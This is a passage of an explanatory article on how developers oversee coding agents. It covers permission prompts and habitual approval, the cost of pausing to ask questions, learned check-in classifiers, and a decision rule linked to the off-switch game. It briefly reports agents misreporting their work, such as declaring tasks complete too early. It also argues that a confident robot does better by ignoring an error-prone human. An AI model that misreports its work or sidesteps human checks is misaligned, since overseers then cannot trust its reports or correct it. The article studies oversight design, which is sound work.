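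Part of the rise may reflect who kept using the tool. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

The study also looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, even though complex tasks presumably contain more decision points. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

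### Planning decisions and execution decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures the division of decisions more directly. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions set the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished. Execution decisions cover details such as the code, the programming language and the commands.

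On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic describes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. Architecture decisions can fit either category. For example, deciding how to store Leth's category list could count as planning, because it is a choice of approach, or as execution, because it looks like a detail of the code. If it counts as execution, the agent would usually have made the choice.

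The averages also give every decision equal weight. A user who settled nine minor points of scope and left the agent to choose the data model would get credit for 90% of the planning. Each decision is attributed to either the user or the agent, so the figures don't distinguish a user who worked out an approach from one who accepted the agent's suggestion.

Silent assumptions are harder for this method to detect, because the classifier can only count decisions it recognises in the transcript, and an agent that never considered an alternative leaves little evidence of a decision. The agent's real share of the decisions is therefore probably larger than the study found.

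Developers differ widely in how much independence they give their agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently their agents worked on each of 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Consistent differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2%. Agents had the least autonomy in planning, which 34% of developers rated 4 or 5, compared with 53% for testing. Even so, 13% let their agents plan independently.

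Two developers on the same project may leave very different decisions to the same agent. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may affect this choice more than the stakes of the task, and they recommend that teams agree on permissions.

The researchers ran the survey in August and September 2026, recruiting through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They received 583 responses and kept 203 after removing duplicate, incomplete and suspiciously fast responses, among others. The respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. About 64% lived in the United States. Because the respondents chose to take part, they may be more interested in agents than most developers.

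### When an answer is a real choice

A person makes a real choice if they would have answered differently given different facts or priorities. If they would have picked the recommended option regardless, they have only confirmed the agent's decision.

People can come to approve permission prompts out of habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

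The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. The decline over a session may have occurred partly because fast clickers reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers did. Still, the result fits what people do in their own projects: as of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Willison noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, but he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe.

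Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions.

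According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Similarly, in SWE-chat, the tool that presents a finished plan accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions.

The comparison suggests that people engage when the question is what to build, though it has limits, since most commands are safe to approve and a rejected plan may need only a small change. Design questions also concern what to build, so users may answer them more carefully than permission prompts. None of these studies measured how often people accept the recommended option, and a recommendation can influence even an attentive reader. If an agent asked fifty design questions in a session, users might well start clicking through those too.

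A person can also pay full attention but not know enough to choose. For the June study, Anthropic had a model rate each user's apparent expertise at the task, from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precise the user's directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other. It applies to the task, not to programming in general, so an accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

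A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

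Each expert prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice's prompt, so experts did not get these results by making the detailed decisions themselves.

Anthropic compared sessions from the same month and broad group of occupations, with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value. This makes it less likely that experts succeeded more often only because they picked easier tasks. However, the measures of expertise and success overlap, because a user who states clearly what they want and checks the result looks like an expert and is also more likely to leave evidence of success in the transcript.

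The study did not measure how novices answer an agent's questions, so any conclusion about how much the questions help them is an inference. Novices might gain the most because they don't know which choices exist, or the least because they would pick an option without understanding it.

Whether a user can make an informed choice probably depends on how the agent words the question. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. A lack of programming experience therefore seems to make little difference if the person knows the subject. Someone building their first app may have no view on soft deletes but can say whether people will use the app on two devices. If the agent can't put a choice in terms the user understands, the answer gives it no new information. It would do better to pick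 a default that is easy to reverse and tell the user what it picked.

Time pressure can make even an informed person's answer a formality. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approve generated code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was more common among developers who felt pressure to keep up with others and those who found approval requests and other interruptions mentally demanding. The correlations are weak (about 0.2), and a single survey can't show what causes what.

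The protocol should relieve some of this pressure because the agent asks before it writes the code, so choosing the second option doesn't require rewriting any code. But the agent waits until the user answers, and someone supervising several agents may pick an option just so that one of them can continue.

### What the protocol can oversee

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that developers can choose the level regardless of what the agent is capable of. Under the human-as-architect protocol, the user is closest to a consultant, because the agent leads the work and asks the user about choices it can't settle. When the agent only asks for permission, the user is an approver.

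Asking the user keeps the agent's work in line with what they want. Tang and colleagues found that in 44% of the episodes where an agent misread a developer's intent, the developer had left something important out of the request and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In one case, a developer asked for pagination and wanted explicit page navigation, but the agent built infinite scrolling, a mistake it would have avoided by asking one question.

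The protocol also gives developers a better basis for taking responsibility for their code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. With a decision record, a developer can see which choices they made and why. But if they clicked through a question they couldn't understand, the record leaves them with the blame for a choice that was really the agent's.

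The main weakness of the protocol as oversight is that the agent chooses which decisions the person sees. If it works for an hour without asking anything, the user can't tell whether there was nothing to decide or the agent missed every decision point. Benchmarks can measure missed decision points only because someone planted them in advance. A few good questions may even make the problem worse, because they give the user some reason to believe that the agent is raising everything important.

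Developers can't rely on an agent's own account of its work to find out what it left out. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misreported its work, for example by declaring a task complete too early. The share of episodes with misreporting grew over time. All of the study's figures, including the 23%, count only problems that the developer noticed.

Anthropic regards stops initiated by the agent as an important kind of oversight, and argues that training models to recognise and act on their own uncertainty complements external safeguards such as permission systems and human oversight. This is reasonable because the two protections have different weaknesses. A permission system can stop a destructive command even when the agent is sure the command is right, but it would let the agent store Leth's categories in settings because the edit itself is harmless. A clarifying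 question could catch the storage problem, but only if the agent had doubts about it.

Anthropic also argues against rules that require a human to approve every action. It says such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people's ability to monitor the agent and intervene matters more. The company benefits commercially when its agents run with fewer interruptions, but the evidence on habitual approval supports its argument.

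According to Anthropic, no mode in Claude Code automatically approves the tool the agent uses to ask questions, not even the mode that bypasses most permission checks. A user who has turned off permission prompts can therefore still answer the agent's questions.

The agent still has to decide to ask, and approving a plan can make that less likely. According to Anthropic, the first option on Claude Code's approval menu usually accepts the plan and starts auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions. The agent is then less likely to raise a conflict that appears only during the build, like the one with `batcher.py` in the rate limiter.

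To find out what an agent has left out, people need a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. One such check is a log of what the agent did, although only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit agent actions. Another is a required stop before certain actions. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code. A team using Claude Code can write a rule that forces a prompt for particular actions in every mode, such as any edit to the database schema, so that the agent has to stop even if it hasn't noticed a decision.

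Such rules cover only the places the team thought to protect. A rule for the data model's files would not have helped Leth, because the agent's mistake was not changing them.

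## What pauses cost and how to make them cheaper

A rule that makes the agent stop before it edits the database schema applies whether or not the developer is at the keyboard. The developer may lose two minutes if they are there to answer, but most of the next working day if the agent stops while they are asleep.

### What a single question costs

The user has to read the options and choose one. If they were busy with something else, they then need time to get back into it. The agent is idle until they choose, which delays everything that depends on its work.

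Suppose a developer gives an agent six hours of work on an app like Leth's at 10 pm, then goes to bed. At 10:03 the agent asks whether categories should sync across the user's devices. The developer sees the question at 8 am and answers it in two minutes. The agent has 5 hours and 57 minutes of work left, so it finishes at 1:59 pm.

The developer took two minutes to decide and wasn't interrupting other work, because the day had just begun. The agent was idle for 9 hours and 59 minutes, but a stopped model does no computing, and nobody would have looked at the result before 8 am anyway. The six-hour delay after 8 am did matter, because a colleague who had planned to test the app at 9 had to wait until the afternoon.

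If the developer had stayed at the desk for another five minutes, the app would have been ready by morning. During the day, the developer may answer within a minute or two, and the main drawback may then be that the pause interrupts their concentration on something else.

### Research on interrupted programmers

Programmers often say that it takes at least 15 minutes to get back into their work after an interruption. *Programmer Interrupted*, a summary of the research, presents this figure as a common claim but adds that interviews with programmers have produced a similar one.

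In recordings of actual work, the time programmers took to resume editing after a break varied widely. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 sessions that 85 programmers recorded in 2005. A new session began whenever a programmer returned to the code editor after at least 15 minutes without activity. Among sessions that included editing, the programmer made the first edit within a minute in only 10% and took more than 30 minutes in about 30%. In the more detailed of the study's two data sets, programmers made their first edit without visiting any other part of the code in just 7.5% of sessions.

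These delays include work as well as recovery, since someone may spend half an hour debugging before changing a line. The researchers also didn't know why each break happened. Every break lasted at least 15 minutes, while answering an agent's question may take one minute.

The effect of a short interruption seems to depend on what the person is doing. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach had 20 students write, read and review C++ code while notifications popped up or someone walked in to ask a question. The students didn't know the interruptions were deliberate. On-screen messages from someone with authority made them take longer to understand code. In code review, the effect depended on the combination of on-screen and in-person interruptions. Students reported more stress when a person interrupted them, although their wristband readings suggested less stress. Developers' own reports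 may therefore be a poor measure of how much a question disrupted them.

Good reminders can help people resume interrupted work. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and DeLine (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. In a lab study, programmers who also saw an automatic summary or timeline of their recent activity completed interrupted tasks at twice the rate of those who had only notes. An agent could give a similar reminder by opening its question with what the user asked for, what it has built so far and which part depends on the answer.

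Most of this research predates coding agents, and none of the programmers studied were working with them. A developer who answers an agent's question today may be returning to another agent's work, or to code they have never read, so recovering from the interruption could be faster or slower than it was in 2005.

### Waiting for one agent or several

More recent studies cover the time people spend waiting for agents. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, then observed 16 others making small web apps or video clips. With an ordinary chat interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time elsewhere, for example on e-mail or shopping.

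Participants who stepped away kept checking on the agent, because it could finish, stall or ask for input at any moment. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere." The possibility of a question can therefore take up attention even on a run that never pauses. Reliable notifications should reduce this checking, because users can ignore the agent until one arrives.

People who run several agents at once sometimes miss an agent's question. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, most commonly three at a time. Some periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting on a question they hadn't seen, which one called "wasting my agent's time". The researchers also surveyed 16 other developers, of whom 11 had missed changes in an agent's status and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing.

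No experiment has isolated how pausing for design questions affects a programmer's productivity. Such an experiment would need to keep the agent and the questions the same and change only the pause. Aporia's users reported no significant difference in workload, but that experiment compared two whole tools.

The closest test used multi-step tasks outside coding. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Users typically notice an error, trace it back, correct it and redo everything after it, so the researchers calculated where to place checks to minimize the expected total time. Compared with checking only at the end, these intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

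Pauses can therefore save time overall by reducing rework. But participants were looking for errors, which may be quicker than comparing two designs. Supervising the agent was also their only task, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a pause disrupts someone who is doing other work.

### What each method does to the overnight job

Suppose that two of the agent's remaining hours depend on where the app stores its categories, and the rest do not. The developer could wake up to very different results:

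| What the agent does | When it finishes | Extra agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and waits | 1:59 pm | None |
| Asks, and gets an answer before the developer leaves | 4:02 am | None |
| Does the unaffected work, then waits | 10:02 am | None |
| Takes a default after ten minutes, and the developer accepts it | 4:10 am | None |
| Takes a default after ten minutes, and the developer rejects it at 8:02 am | 10:02 am or later | At least two hours |
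| Builds both versions, one after the other | 6:00 am | Two hours |

The table assumes that everything goes smoothly. In practice, each method gives something up.

### Grouping questions at the start

The easiest fix is for the agent to spend a few minutes reading the project, ask as many of its questions as it can while the user is still there, and then begin. This may also produce better software. In an additional experiment, *SWE-Clar* compared agents that finished asking before they coded with agents that could alternate between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.0 on implementation when it asked first and 26.0 when it could alternate. Its score for understanding the client's requirements also dropped, from 71.8 to 59.0. A second model showed the same pattern.

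*SWE-Clar* suggests that new answers may have kept changing what the agent had understood and decided while old code was still in place. It recommends that an agent update its requirements, plan and tests whenever a late answer overturns an assumption.

Grouping questions at the start misses the ones nobody can foresee, such as how to handle the rate limiter's conflict with `batcher.py`. *SWE-Clar* tests new software, which has less existing code to cause such surprises. An agent should ask early but still be able to pause later. A long list of early questions also makes the user settle choices before seeing anything run, and the user may click through the last few.

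### Continuing with unaffected work

While an agent waits for an answer about categories, it can still build the login screen, but it has to judge correctly which work the answer won't affect. A search page might seem unaffected, but if the agent adds a category filter that reads the list from the app's settings, it has made the choice it asked the human to make.

Switching tasks also hurts agents' performance. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven agent configurations on programming tasks that they had to leave unfinished and return to after working on others. All seven completed fewer tasks, at higher cost, than when they worked without interruption. Adding a module to help agents resume tasks raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points in one harness, OpenCode, when the agents switched between tasks in the same project.

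The agent should save its work before it asks a question. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific research that always commits its work before asking, so an answer can't refer to something that doesn't exist.

### Answering from a queue

A queue collects the questions from several agents in one place, so the user can answer them together when convenient. *ParallelPilot* is a dashboard that does this. When an agent needs input, its card turns yellow, blinks, and shows the question and a button that opens the agent's terminal.

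Sixteen developers used GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, on two sets of six small tasks, one with the dashboard and one without it, and had 20 minutes for each set. They completed an average of 5.69 tasks with the dashboard and 4.19 without it, and they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with it. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they noticed when agents had finished or needed them at 6.19 with the dashboard and 3.63 without it.

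The faster rate can't be attributed to the queue alone, because the dashboard also identified which tasks could safely run at the same time and kept a log for each agent. The software may also not have been as good, since Long and colleagues checked completed tasks only lightly and participants didn't have to review the code.

Participants did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. One described a tendency to "just keep going forward" and inspect less deeply. A queue makes questions easy to find, but the user still needs to know enough about the work to answer them. The queue may also encourage people to treat design choices as items to clear.

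Questions can go out of date before the user answers them. In *Research-Native by Construction*, each question has an identifier calculated from the decision and its options. If the options change, so does the identifier, and the system rejects an answer to the old version. Without a check like this, a user could choose "option 2" from a list that the agent has since rewritten.

### Setting a time limit

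If a pause has a time limit, the agent proceeds with a default choice when the developer doesn't answer in time. This keeps the job moving but no longer guarantees that a human decided. The developer loses nothing if the default is right, but if it is wrong, an overnight job finishes no earlier than if the agent had done the work that didn't depend on the decision and then waited. The developer also has to notice the problem first.

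Anthropic says Claude Code uses its own judgment when the timer on a question runs out, but according to Tsukuboshi, it takes whichever option is selected in the dialog at that moment. A user who moves down to read the third option and then answers the phone could end up choosing it. According to *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, Claude Code reads the timer setting only from each user's own configuration, so a team can't turn the timer off in a project's shared settings. A Cursor bug report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, describes typed answers disappearing when the time limit expired and the agent ignoring late replies.

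*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) traces Codex's 60-second limit to an optional field in the call the agent makes to ask a question. Setting a separate limit for each question makes sense, since a question about a button's colour can safely get less time than one about a data model. But if the agent fills in the field, it also decides how long the user has to think. Mercer recommends giving the agent a standing instruction to leave the field out, or using a hook to remove it.

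A safer design lets only some questions expire. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* lets users choose how much autonomy it has, but even at the highest setting it never automatically approves permission requests or high-risk confirmations.

### Building two versions

Two of the 16 participants in the study by Pu and colleagues said they sometimes ran the same prompt in several tabs and compared the results. An agent could produce several versions at a decision point, so that the user chooses between working programs instead of descriptions.

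Building both versions takes more computing, and comparing two programs usually takes the user longer than answering a question. The number of versions also grows quickly, since three independent choices with two options each require eight. The method suits page layouts better than data models because the user has to be able to see the difference. Both versions of the category list would look the same on the developer's phone, so the agent would still have to explain what happens on a second device.

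### Recording assumptions for later review

The agent can also choose for itself, write down the choice and continue. This removes the pause, along with the protection it gave.

Pu and colleagues tested a way to restore some of that protection. Their tool, Sidecar, is a second chat beside the agent's chat. While the agent works, Sidecar lists choices that the user's prompt didn't specify, with the relevant evidence, and suggests ideas to explore. It cannot change the agent's work. Six of the 16 participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, and one used such a warning to interrupt the agent.

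With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other tabs, and the median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3 out of 7. However, the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Some of that effort went into thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, but some went into working out how the suggestions related to it. For example, a designer without a coding background saw choices about an algorithm when she wanted to know about fonts and spacing. Each participant used Sidecar for only about 15 minutes, and five mentioned its novelty, so people might pay less attention to it after a month.

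### Hedwig: learning when to stop

All these methods apply the same policy to everyone or leave users to set their own. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses each developer's past responses to learn when to check in.

In a survey of 21 engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 engineers) and losing their own understanding of the code (12).

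When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig first checks it against fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder. A classifier then scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's demonstration, the score has three possible results:

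- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead and appears only in the final summary.
- From 0.20 to 0.90, it goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for review afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer.

After each response, Hedwig adjusts the weights and saves them for that project. The middle band is so wide that an action with a 25% chance of developer approval would go ahead without a pause, if the score is a fair estimate of that chance.

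Hedwig also saves the developer's corrections and design choices as text and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. In the demonstration, the agent asks whether a new function should take a query, as the existing ones do. The developer says yes, and the agent doesn't ask again in the next session. The saved text works much like a decision record, and it makes pausing less of a burden without requiring Hedwig to guess how much the developer trusts the agent.

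Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real users. They trained it on 20 synthetic decisions from each developer, replayed three times, then had it complete two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with each developer's preferences written in its instruction file. Another model judged which operations needed a check-in.

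| Developer | Tool | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed |

Hedwig protected the cautious developer better but interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. Shukla and colleagues put the time for an extra check-in at two seconds. That may be reasonable for someone already watching the terminal, but it leaves out the time needed to get back to other work. They ran each test only once and describe the results as illustrative.

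The learned weights also seem to have moved in the wrong direction. The cautious developer had denied risky kinds of change, such as edits to a public interface, so Hedwig should have become stricter about them. But by the paper's definition, the weight on risky changes shifted towards automatic approval for this developer (+0.24) and towards a check-in for the permissive one (−0.33). Either the paper has the sign backwards, or the classifier learned the opposite of what it should have.

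Even a classifier that learns correctly can pick up the wrong preferences if the approvals it learns from are careless. If a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions, Hedwig infers that they want fewer check-ins and skips review of low-risk plans. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, many of them probably out of habit, so the average user would pass that threshold. Hedwig would then pause less often, giving the user fewer chances to correct it by saying no.

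Hedwig has some protection against this. It records how carefully developers review changes, still checks in with trusted developers about certain structural changes, and lets developers withdraw their trust in one area without resetting the rest. It could also give less weight to approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the change.

But even careful approvals can make Hedwig less likely to pause at a design decision. In the paper's example, after five approvals of changes to a utility file, Hedwig is less likely to check in about that file again. If Leth had approved five harmless edits to his app's settings, Hedwig would have been less likely to stop at the sixth, which moved the category list into the settings.

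## When a pause is worth its cost

Hedwig's score estimates whether a developer would approve an action. To decide whether to ask, an agent also has to weigh the work a wrong choice would waste against the disruption of pausing. A one-in-five chance of error justifies a question if the error would waste six hours of work, but probably not if it would waste five minutes.

### A rule for asking

Horvitz built this kind of comparison into LookOut, his e-mail scheduling program. Doing nothing, asking the user and filling in an appointment each had one value if the user wanted to schedule something and another if they didn't. Weighting each choice's two values by their probabilities gives its expected value, and the best choice has the highest expected value.

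Filling in the appointment helps most when the user wants one and does the most harm when they don't. Asking first reduces both the benefit and the harm. So as the probability that the user wants an appointment rises, the best choice shifts from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

A coding agent already has its assignment, so it only has to choose between asking and building on its guess. The comparison needs four numbers:

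- *a* = the chance that the agent's guess is wrong
- *h* = the chance that the human's answer is wrong
- *R* = the rework after a wrong choice, in minutes
- *Q* = the cost of the pause, in minutes

Building on the guess costs *aR* minutes on average. Asking costs *Q* minutes for certain, plus *hR* on average because the human may choose badly. Asking is therefore better when *aR* > *Q* + *hR*, which rearranges to:

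(*a* − *h*) × *R* > *Q*

Horvitz's equations have no term for a human who answers wrongly, so *h* is an addition to his model.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being wrong about where to keep a list, the user has a 10% chance, a mistake takes 90 minutes to fix, and the pause takes 10 minutes. Asking lowers the chance of a mistake by 20 percentage points, which saves 0.2 × 90 = 18 minutes of rework on average. That is longer than the pause, so the agent should ask. If the mistake would take only 30 minutes to fix, asking saves 6 minutes on average and the agent should proceed without asking. The break-even point is 50 minutes of rework.

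If a user always accepts the recommended option, *h* equals *a*, and asking saves no rework, however much is at stake. If the agent could settle the question better than the user, for example by timing the two caching schemes, *h* is larger than *a*, and asking makes the expected result worse even if the user answers instantly.

A question is also pointless if the agent would build the same thing whatever the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more carefully that a question can't be worth asking if the answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it is authorized to do, or the value of its later actions. Authorization matters because an agent may be certain of the answer and still need somebody's consent, and a rule based only on time doesn't account for that.

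The amount of rework depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore includes the chance that the user will correct the agent when it estimates the value of acting now. Suppose the agent in the example builds on its guess but leaves a note, and the user catches half of the wrong guesses early enough to fix them in 20 minutes. The average rework after a wrong guess falls from 90 minutes to 55, so building on the guess adds an average of 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 minutes. Asking still adds an average of 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19 minutes, because a user who chose the wrong option has no reason to object to the note, so the agent should now build without asking.

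### Grouped questions

Part of the time a pause takes doesn't depend on how many questions the user answers. Suppose a 10-minute pause consists of eight minutes of waiting and getting back to other work, and two minutes of reading and answering one question.

An agent might have three unrelated questions, each with 30 minutes of rework at stake and the same chances of error as before. Asking any one of them alone saves 6 minutes but takes 10, so it isn't worth doing. Asking all three on a single card saves 18 minutes and takes 14 (8 for the interruption and 2 for each question), so the agent should ask them all. Once it is going to interrupt anyway, any further question that saves more than 2 minutes is worth adding.

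Grouping questions on one card works only if the user reads it as carefully as a card with a single question. If asking three questions at once raises the user's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the answers together save 9 minutes, which is no longer enough to justify the pause. The questions also have to be ready at the same time. If the agent holds one back until it has two more, it may build on its guess about the answer while it waits.

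### Why the numbers are hard to know

If a wrong choice takes 90 minutes to redo, the human has a 10% chance of choosing wrong, and a pause takes 10 minutes, the agent should ask when its own chance of choosing wrong is above about 21%. If that chance is really 30% but the agent estimates 20%, it will build without asking and lose eight minutes on average compared with asking. Higher stakes leave more room for a bad estimate. With ten hours of rework, the threshold falls to about 12%, so the same 20% estimate would lead the agent to ask. But an agent that doesn't notice the choice won't ask, however high the stakes.

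In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the language model itself estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, predicts how the user would reply to each possible question, and calculates how much the reply would improve its final choice on average. It asks the question with the largest benefit if that benefit exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. Otherwise, it acts.

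One test combined two guessing games. Identifying an animal earned 1 point, and identifying a disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor earned 10. When each question subtracted 0.05 points in both games, the agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a method based on confidence alone would have stopped. Across all tests, the agent's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

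The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0, so the method's questions lost more points than they gained. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. None of the tests involved programming, and the experiments supplied the possible questions and final actions in advance, whereas a coding agent has to come up with both.

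The other numbers are just as hard to estimate. The human's chance of error depends on how clearly the agent explains the options, so the agent influences one of the numbers it is trying to estimate. How much a pause disrupts the user depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz found that people wanted more time on longer e-mails before LookOut offered help, so he made its delay depend on the length of the message.

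LookOut also let users set the two threshold probabilities directly. A developer could do something similar by telling a coding agent to ask before doing anything that would take more than an hour to undo. This rule is cruder than a calculation, but it depends on the time needed to undo an action, which is probably the number a developer can estimate best.

### The off-switch game

Under the rule, an agent asks questions to save time. AI safety research offers a related argument for why an agent should let a human overrule it.

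*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, without asking the human. It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

A perfectly rational human allows an action if its value is positive and stops it if its value is negative. The robot therefore loses nothing by waiting, since the human blocks only actions that the robot would also reject given their true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

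The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20. The first robot below thinks there is a 70% chance that its action is good, and the second thinks there is a 95% chance:

| What the robot does | Expected value at 70% | Expected value at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | 7.0 | 9.5 |
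| Waits for a human who errs 10% of the time | 5.7 | 8.45 |

A robot that is unsure whether its action is good gains a great deal by waiting for a human's decision, even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot is confident, it does slightly better by ignoring that human, who would block good actions more often than catch the rare bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is:

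Δ = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *c* is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess, and *s* measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, so *s* is zero for a human who decides at random. Greater uncertainty raises the first part of the formula, and greater human error lowers *s*. In the paper's example, waiting is a mistake for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about where it should go, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

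The game leads to nearly the same condition as the rule for asking. In the game, waiting has no cost, so *Q* is zero and the agent should ask whenever *a* is greater than *h*. If the human is never wrong, the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt. That conclusion no longer holds when pausing has a cost, as it does for coding agents.

Making agents doubt everything to keep them deferential would make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that exaggerating the uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot with too much doubt consults the human so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several other models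 of imperfect humans, and finds that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

In the game, as with a permission prompt, the human can only allow or block a single action, not choose between designs. The human is also the robot's only source of information, whereas a coding agent can read the project's history or run a test, which often removes the doubt that would have made it defer.

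The game's argument depends on the agent's estimate of its uncertainty. An overconfident agent will decide to proceed in exactly the cases where a person most needs to stop it, which is one more reason for the harness to enforce some pauses.

### When an answer comes too late

A question worth asking at the start of a job can be worthless near the end. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a question's value falls.

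The researchers, from PricewaterhouseCoopers, used 84 versions of tasks with necessary information removed. The missing piece was a goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to existing code.

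In some runs the agent had the complete request from the start, and in others part of the request was left out and never supplied. In the rest, a message supplied the missing part after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual length of a fully informed run. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment tests the effect of when an answer arrives, separately from an agent's skill at noticing that something is missing. Each agent had three attempts and had to succeed in at least one.

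These are the success rates for five of the combinations:

| Missing information | Complete request | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
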